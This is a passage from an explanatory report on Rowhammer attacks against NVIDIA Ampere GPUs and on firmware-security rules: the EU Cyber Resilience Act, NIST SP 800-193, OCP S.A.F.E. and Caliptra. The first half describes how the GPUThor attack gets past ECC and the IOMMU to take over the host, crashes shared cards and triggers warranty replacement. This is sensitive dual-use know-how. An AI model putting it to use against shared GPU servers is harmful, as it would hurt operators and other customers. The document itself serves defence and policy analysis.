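| What the GPU does | Detects the error and stops all programs | Changes a fourth bit and reports a successful correction |
| Control of the host | Yes, with the IOMMU off | Yes, even with the IOMMU on |

When two bits flip, ECC detects the error as designed, but the GPU reacts too slowly. Programs keep running for up to 10 milliseconds after detection and can use the corrupted page table during that time. The attack took less than one millisecond to give the researchers' program full rights on the host, and the program kept those rights after the GPU had stopped.

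Three bit flips are more dangerous because the system keeps running, which gives the attacker time to use the driver flaw from GPUBreach. The team found only one such case but tested only about 1% of the card's memory, so the card may well have others.

ECC still made the attack much harder. The search for suitable flips took about four days instead of less than a minute, and the attack itself then took under two minutes. The positions of the weak cells vary from card to card, so a provider can force a customer who rents for a day to restart the search by assigning a different card next time.

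### How an attack can get a card marked for replacement

When an Ampere GPU detects an uncorrectable memory error, it marks the affected row as bad and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spare rows. After the ninth such error in one bank, the GPU sets a warning that makes it eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty. This system is meant for failing memory, but it cannot distinguish a failing cell from one that an attacker has flipped.

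On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor triggered the warning within 18 hours. A dishonest owner could use this to get a new card for free. A customer could also trigger the warning on a rented card, and the provider might then take a working GPU out of service. Once a bank runs out of spare rows, its remaining weak rows stay in use, which makes later attacks easier.

An attacker can cause disruption without taking control of the system. On the four cards tested, an error that ECC cannot correct stops every program on the GPU, including those of other customers.

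**Example – the cost of repeated crashes**

On the A6000, the attack caused an average of 23.5 crashes in 24 hours of hammering. Earlier research on GPU servers found that recovering from a crash takes about 0.3 hours, so the crashes would add about seven hours of downtime. The server would be unavailable for 7 of every 31 hours, or nearly 23% of the time. Other customers would also lose any unsaved work.

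### NVIDIA's notice of August 2026

The researchers reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and kept it secret until 25 August at the company's request. The Next Web dates NVIDIA's new notice to 21 August. OSG (2026), the research computing consortium, summarises the notice and adds that the problem has no CVE. Scanners that look for CVEs will therefore not find it.

NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how customers share GPUs, and use data-centre products where security matters most. OSG warns that a driver update alone is not a full fix.

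According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit a takeover of the host. This is true for the two-flip attack. But *GPUThor* reports that the three-flip attack worked with the IOMMU on, because it used the unchecked messages in the driver. How well the IOMMU protects the host therefore depends on whether NVIDIA has fixed the driver.

The researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026, the first day of the conference where they were due to present the paper. Operators should assume that attackers have the code. The GPUBreach code was already public, and the GPUThor paper describes the new method in enough detail for skilled attackers to write their own.

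### Which GPUs are affected

All the cards on which GPUThor worked are Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6. The team found no flips on several other GPUs:

- the A10, an Ampere server GPU that also has GDDR6
- newer cards of the Ada generation, including the L4 and L40
- the RTX 4090, a gaming card with GDDR6X, a faster version of the memory
- the A30, a server GPU with HBM2.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor. The A100, H100 and most other GPUs for training large models use newer versions of it. None of the five attacks has caused bit flips in HBM on a GPU, so operators of H100 servers have much less to worry about for now.

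The negative results do not prove that these GPUs are safe. The team tested one gigabyte of memory on each, using a method they had developed for other cards. *GPUThor* also cites a 2023 study of Rowhammer in HBM2 chips, so HBM is not inherently immune. Getting past its defences may require a different method.

The Next Web argues that an attack on the A100 may be possible because three flips in one block would get past its ECC too, but the researchers did not produce any flips on that GPU. The A100 and newer server GPUs can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which would make it harder for an attacker to crash other customers' programs.

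### What operators can do now

The table shows what the published attacks could do on a vulnerable card in a machine where the attacker can run ordinary GPU programs.

| Protection in use | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| None | Take over the host within minutes |
| IOMMU only | Take over the host, unless the driver checks the GPU's messages |
| ECC only | Take over the host after about four days of searching |
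| ECC and IOMMU | Take over the host after finding a block with three flips, unless the driver checks the GPU's messages |
| ECC, IOMMU and a driver that checks the GPU's messages | Crash the GPU and, with three flips, read or change other programs' data on it |

On ten A6000s, ECC takes up 30 gigabytes of memory in total and, at worst, reduces output by one card's worth of work. This is reasonable wherever people run programs that the operator has not checked. It is harder to justify on a workstation that runs only trusted programs, although a malicious model file could still bring an attack onto it. ECC also protects against ordinary memory errors, which can spoil a long calculation.

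Unrelated customers should not share one of these cards. Giving each customer a virtual machine with a whole GPU removes most of the danger, but a customer could still crash the card or use up its spare memory rows, so the operator should check for replaced rows after each rental.

GPUBreach also does not work when several virtual machines take turns on one GPU through vGPU software, because in that setup NVIDIA turns off a memory function the attack needs. Lin and colleagues did not determine whether it works on a GPU in confidential computing mode or on one divided by NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature.

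Monitoring can reveal an attack, since a healthy card should report few corrected errors. Alerts need to trigger early, because the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The GPU also counts a block with three flips as successfully corrected, so even one reported correction may mean data has changed. But an attacker who searches for days is likely to cause many ordinary corrections before finding such a block.

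### Defences that NVIDIA and memory makers could add

NVIDIA could deliver some of the proposed defences in a driver update. The driver could check the GPU's messages and also keep page tables in a separate area of memory, away from rows that programs can open. A program could then no longer flip bits in the page tables directly by hammering its own rows. *GPUBreach* mentions an indirect method known from ordinary processors but describes it as harder to use on GPUs. Separating the page tables looks like the most useful change for existing cards, though it would not protect model weights and other data.

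Other driver changes would have greater drawbacks. The driver could limit the use of small memory pages, which the attack needs, but programs that move data back and forth between the host and the GPU might then wait up to 256 times as long for that data. Putting page tables in random places would make the attack less reliable but would not prevent it.

Refreshing the memory more often is an older defense. Doubling the refresh rate would probably have stopped GPUHammer, which barely reached the number of row openings it needed. Stopping GPUThor this way would require refreshing about nine times as often, based on the weakest cell the team found. That would make the GPU much slower, because memory cannot serve programs while it refreshes.

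Better protection requires new hardware. Memory chips could count how often a program opens each row and refresh neighbouring rows before any bit flips. This would deal with the cause, but nobody has measured how much it would slow a GPU. Stronger ECC could repair several flips in a block, but it would use more memory and reduce speed. A GPU could also store a cryptographic check value with each page table and refuse to use a table that has changed, which would block the takeover but not a crash. Newer memory types, such as HBM3 and GDDR7, have additional ECC inside the chips, but researchers have already defeated similar protection in the main memory of ordinary computers.

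## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and technical standards for firmware

Until recently, vendors could largely decide how long to fix an accelerator's drivers and firmware, and whether to tell anyone about attacks. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, limits that choice. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network, including products from companies based elsewhere. It also covers components sold separately. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* (2026) lists integrated circuits and firmware as examples, so the Act can apply to accelerators, their drivers and BMC firmware.

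### Dates and fines

The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe security incidents. The other duties, including those on the support period, start on 11 December 2027.

Later changes have not moved these dates. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed but dates the current version to 20 November 2024, when the Act was first published, so the change was probably a correction. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists a provision, in force since 2 August 2026, on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, but this provision seems to amend the EU's AI Act.

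A manufacturer that violates its main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €600 million, which includes every large chip company. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €2.5 billion. Authorities have to consider how serious the violation was, and they cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

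### What a manufacturer owes

The table compares the main duties from December 2027 with some current practices.

| Duty | What it could change for accelerators |
|---|---|
| Support the product for as long as people can expect to use it, and for at least five years unless its expected use is shorter | Little for NVIDIA's gaming cards, some of which get fixes for over ten years; more for products that vendors abandon early |
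| State the month and year when support ends, before the customer buys | A buyer could compare cards by their remaining support |
| Provide security updates without delay and free of charge | Server makers could no longer keep security fixes for customers with a support contract |
| Describe each flaw publicly once a fix is available | AMD would need a good reason to wait eight months, as it did with an MI300X flaw |
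| Sell the product with secure default settings | Vendors would find it harder to leave a protection off, as AMD does with its fix for leaks between programs |
| Sell the product without known exploitable flaws | A manufacturer could not ship new cards with old, vulnerable firmware |

Five years is the minimum support period. The European Union lists motherboards and microprocessors as hardware that people often use for longer, in which case manufacturers should also support it for longer.

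A manufacturer does not have to maintain every old driver branch for that long. It may fix only the latest version of its software if customers can move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their other hardware or software. If a card cannot run the latest version, the manufacturer should keep fixing the newest one the card can run. The Act does not specify whether staff time counts as an extra cost, which matters for some Hopper GPUs because they need new board firmware before they can run R580 or R595.

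The Act also calls for manufacturers to release security fixes separately from new functions where possible. Separate fixes should be easier to test, but they also help attackers find the repaired code, as with NVIDIA's security-only driver 582.78. In justified cases, a manufacturer may delay describing a flaw until customers have had a chance to install the fix.

Operators can still schedule updates themselves. The requirement for automatic updates does not apply to components, or to products for professional networks where an automatic update could disrupt work.

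### When a manufacturer has to report an attack

A manufacturer must report a flaw once it has reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited the flaw. A demonstration by researchers, such as GPUThor, does not trigger this duty. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the manufacturer must begin a first assessment immediately, and the reporting period starts when that assessment makes it reasonably certain of the exploitation.

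| | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller report | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller report |

Severe incidents include an attack on the manufacturer itself that could put its customers at risk, such as one that inserts malicious code into an update. The theft of a working signing key would probably also qualify.

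Reports go through a single website to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The website is now running, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The manufacturer must also warn affected users.

These reports could eventually help show whether attackers use flaws in data-centre GPU drivers, a question that public lists of exploited flaws cannot settle. But the reports are confidential, and manufacturers can report only attacks that someone has noticed. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028.

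### One accelerator sold in 2028

**Example – a card with seven years of support**

If a university buys an accelerator card in March 2028 and the manufacturer expects customers to use it for seven years, support has to last until March 2035. A manufacturer that maintained each driver branch for three years, as NVIDIA does with its long-term branches, would need at least three successive branches to cover that period.

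| Date | Event | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | The card enters the EU market | State when support ends and ship the card without known exploitable flaws |
| May 2030 | Researchers find a driver flaw that nobody has exploited | Fix it without delay and describe it publicly; no 24-hour report |
| Monday 3 June 2030, 9:00 | The manufacturer becomes reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting another flaw | Send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and a fuller report by 9:00 on Thursday |
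| 20 June 2030 | The fix for the exploited flaw is ready | Send a final report by 4 July |
| February 2035 | The manufacturer releases its last fix | Keep it available until February 2045 |
| After March 2035 | Attackers exploit a new flaw | Report it and warn users; no duty to fix it |

After the support period, the manufacturer should consider giving the source code to the public or to a company that will continue maintaining it, but is not obliged to do so. If the firmware is signed, volunteers could repair the code, but the chip would reject their version unless the manufacturer signed it or gave owners a way to install their own keys.

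### Who the manufacturer is

Under the Act, a manufacturer is a company that makes a product, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. A GPU server can therefore have several manufacturers, each responsible for its own product.

| Company | What it is responsible for |
|---|---|
| Server maker | The whole server, including the GPUs and BMC firmware it bought from others |
| GPU designer | The GPU or GPU board, if it sells these separately in the EU, and the driver it offers to EU users |
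| Maker of a graphics card that uses another company's chip | The whole card, including the chip |
| BMC firmware company | Its firmware, if it sells this separately in the EU |
| Importer | Checking that a manufacturer from outside the EU has done the required assessment and paperwork |

If attackers exploit a flaw in AMI's BMC firmware, for example, the server maker has to act even though AMI wrote the code. It has to tell AMI about any flaw it finds, fix the flaw in its own servers and share its fix. It also has to check a component's supplier before choosing the component, for instance by checking how regularly the supplier has released security updates.

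The Act can require a server maker to fix firmware that it cannot fix alone. For example, only NVIDIA can sign firmware for its GPUs. This matters most if NVIDIA sells the GPU board to a factory in Asia and only the finished server enters the EU. The board may then not count as a separate product on the EU market, which would leave the server maker with the legal duty to fix it. Server makers therefore need contracts that oblige their suppliers to provide fixes for the server's whole support period.

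Lawyers disagree about whether resellers that put their own name on a finished product already have to report attacks. The Mondaq article on the 24-hour deadline says they do, because it treats them as manufacturers. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) argues that the rule treating them as manufacturers does not yet seem to apply. The second reading fits the text better, because only the Act's article on reporting took effect in September 2026, and the rule about resellers is in another article. The two readings will have the same result from December 2027, when the rule about resellers also applies.

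### Cards already sold

Most of the Act does not apply to cards that entered the EU market before 11 December 2027, unless somebody later modifies them substantially. The reporting duty does apply to them, even after support has ended. If NVIDIA learned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in its old Kepler driver, it would have to report the attacks and warn users, but it would not have to fix the driver.

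A buyer's rights under the Act depend on when the individual card first entered the EU market, regardless of when the company designed the model. Two identical cards bought on the same day in 2028 could therefore come with different rights if one had been in a European distributor's warehouse since 2027. Buyers should ask for the support date in writing.

### Open-source drivers

The Act covers open-source software only if somebody supplies it as part of a business, so it does not cover volunteers who maintain a free driver for Google's Coral cards. A camera company that builds this driver into a product becomes responsible for the driver's flaws.

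NVIDIA supplies its open kernel modules for hardware that it sells, so the exemption for non-commercial software probably does not help it.

Foundations and companies that provide lasting support for open-source projects can count as "stewards". They need a security policy, must cooperate with authorities and will have limited reporting duties from December 2027, but authorities cannot fine them.

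### Rented GPUs

A cloud GPU rental service is not normally a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. NIS2, a separate EU law on the security of important organisations, covers medium-sized and large cloud providers. The servers these providers buy are still products under the Act, so the manufacturers must supply fixes. But the Act does not require providers to install those fixes or tell customers which firmware a rented server runs, so it may change very little for customers whose provider is slow to install updates.

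An online service can fall under the Act if a product's manufacturer runs it and the product needs it for one of its functions. NVIDIA's attestation service probably qualifies, in which case NVIDIA would have to secure it as part of the GPU. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* describes rules under which software that a cloud provider gives customers to install on their own computers can also count as a product.

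### What the text leaves unclear

The European Commission published guidance with 67 practical examples on 27 July 2026, according to its announcement, European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding, and several questions about accelerators remain difficult:

- **How fast a fix must arrive.** The Act requires fixes "without delay" but sets no number of days. A manufacturer could argue that a complicated driver fix needs months of testing.
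- **Flaws in hardware.** It is uncertain whether a company may sell a card in 2028 if researchers have shown that Rowhammer works on it. The ban on known flaws depends on the product's risks and on whether an attack is practical. The manufacturer has a better case for a workstation with one user than for a shared server.
- **Whether an accelerator is an "important" product.** The Act has stricter checks for processors "with security-related functionalities". An H100 has such functions, but the category depends on a product's core function, which for a GPU is arithmetic. It probably falls outside, and the manufacturer can then assess the product itself.
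- **Chips that a company keeps.** A cloud company may design an accelerator, install it only in its own data centres and rent out computing time. It may never put the chip on the market in the Act's sense, in which case nobody owes a support period for it.

Technical standards should settle some of these questions. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) lists password managers, toys and wearables among the products covered by 17 draft standards, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026) adds network devices. Neither article mentions accelerators. The first European standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November, according to the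 European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### Objections and replies

Technology companies feared that fixing an old product could bring the whole product under the new rules, which would discourage fixes. They also feared that every small update would restart the five-year support period. *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, reports that under the Commission's guidance only a substantially modified part has to comply, and small updates do not automatically restart the period.

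The coalition still objects that some cloud services might have to comply with both this Act and NIS2. It also wants clearer rules on when a company can reuse one risk assessment for a family of products. Such rules would help GPU vendors, because one driver often supports many GPU models.

A related complaint is that companies may have to report one attack under several laws. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for these reports. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, another industry group, welcomes the idea but wants the entry point to cover the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act too. This would save companies work without weakening their duty to report.

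Security specialists raised a more serious objection in a 2023 open letter, warning that a government database of unfixed flaws would attract spies and that governments might use the flaws themselves. In exceptional cases, the final Act lets the national team that first receives a report delay sharing it with other countries, and in rarer cases ENISA receives only general information at first. These limits reduce the danger but do not remove it. The early warning also requires little technical detail, so a manufacturer can often report an attack without explaining how to repeat it.

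Open-source organisations warned in 2023 that an early draft of the Act could drive developers away by making them liable for software they gave away. The exemption for non-commercial software and the lighter rules for stewards address most of this concern. The coalition notes that the Commission has not clarified whether giving a project only occasional help could make an organisation a steward. This uncertainty might lead some organisations to stop helping.

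The Commission believes that AI models with cybersecurity skills make it more urgent to apply the Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands*.

### NIST SP 800-193: protect, detect, recover

The Act sets goals but leaves the technical design to manufacturers. Voluntary guidelines go into more detail on firmware. NIST, the US standards institute, published one of the best known, SP 800-193, in 2018. It covers firmware throughout a computer, including the GPU and the BMC, and has three parts:

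- **Protect:** the device accepts only firmware updates with a valid signature and blocks other ways of changing its firmware.
- **Detect:** the device checks whether somebody has altered its firmware or important settings, usually before the firmware starts.
- **Recover:** the device restores a good copy from a protected place, either automatically or when an administrator asks for it.

Each part relies on a root of trust, which the rest of the system cannot change. If an attacker rewrites a BMC's flash chip, for example, the root of trust should detect the change at the next start and load the clean copy. Without the third part, the server might detect the attack but be unable to start.

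The guidelines do not help much against mistakes in genuine firmware. The MegaRAC login bypass was in code that server makers had released themselves, so the code would have passed a signature check, and recovery could have restored the same flaw.

NIST does not certify products against SP 800-193, so buyers often have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Supermicro advertises the root of trust in many of its servers, including GPU servers, as compliant, but on one of its boards that Ivanov tested, the root of trust checked only the boot loader. Buyers should ask which pieces of firmware the root of trust checks and how the server recovers each of them.

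### OCP S.A.F.E.: an outside review of the code

The Open Compute Project (OCP), in which data-centre operators and hardware makers share designs, started a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E. in 2023. It is meant for closed firmware, which customers cannot inspect for mistakes themselves. A review works as follows:

1. The device's manufacturer hires a security company that OCP has approved and shows it the source code.
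2. The reviewers look for flaws, and the manufacturer fixes what they find.
3. The reviewers sign a short public report that identifies the exact firmware by its hash and lists any flaws that remain. The full findings can stay private.
4. A customer compares this hash with the one in the device's attestation report.

A matching hash shows that the device runs the firmware that outside reviewers examined, though they may have missed flaws. Each new firmware version has a new hash, so a vendor that releases fixes every few months needs repeated reviews, although reviewers can focus on what changed.

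Google and Microsoft helped start the programme. Both design accelerators, but they also buy large numbers of devices from other companies and can ask those suppliers for a review. Customers can learn little about a particular GPU from its vendor's participation, because each report covers specific firmware. They should look for a report on the firmware version they plan to run.

### Caliptra: an open root of trust

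Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it through the Open Compute Project (OCP) in 2022. A chip designer builds it into a larger chip, such as a GPU, where it has its own small processor, boot code and encryption hardware.

When the chip powers on, Caliptra's fixed boot code checks the signature on Caliptra's own firmware and starts it. Caliptra then records hashes of the other firmware on the chip and signs them for attestation. In the first version, other parts of the chip had to load and verify most of the firmware. The second version can take over more of that work and adds signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

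Caliptra's design is public, so outsiders can look for mistakes in it before a company builds millions of chips. This is especially valuable for boot code, which nobody can change afterwards. But a flaw in the shared design could affect several vendors. The GPU's other firmware can remain closed, and Caliptra does not address flaws in the host driver.

All four founders of Caliptra design accelerators, but not every chip they sell contains it, so customers have to check each product. NVIDIA's H100 and B200, for instance, boot with the company's own security processor.

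No published study appears to compare successful attacks on devices with and without SP 800-193, S.A.F.E. or Caliptra. The case for them rests mainly on the kinds of attack they should block, and it is strong for forged firmware but much weaker for driver flaws, which make up most of NVIDIA's GPU bulletins.

### Rules in the United States

No general US law requires an accelerator maker to support its products for five years or to report exploited flaws within 24 hours. CISA's deadlines for fixing exploited flaws apply to federal agencies that use a product, not to the company that made it. A 2020 federal law sets security standards for some connected devices that agencies buy, but it excludes conventional computers. California requires "reasonable" security features in connected devices but sets no fixed support period. The proposed Chip Security Act concerns the location of exported chips,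 not security updates.

US customers may benefit from the EU Cyber Resilience Act, since a vendor has little reason to write a driver fix for Europe and withhold it elsewhere. The Act would not give them a right to the fix, but large buyers can get firmer promises by writing a support end date and deadlines for fixes into their contracts.
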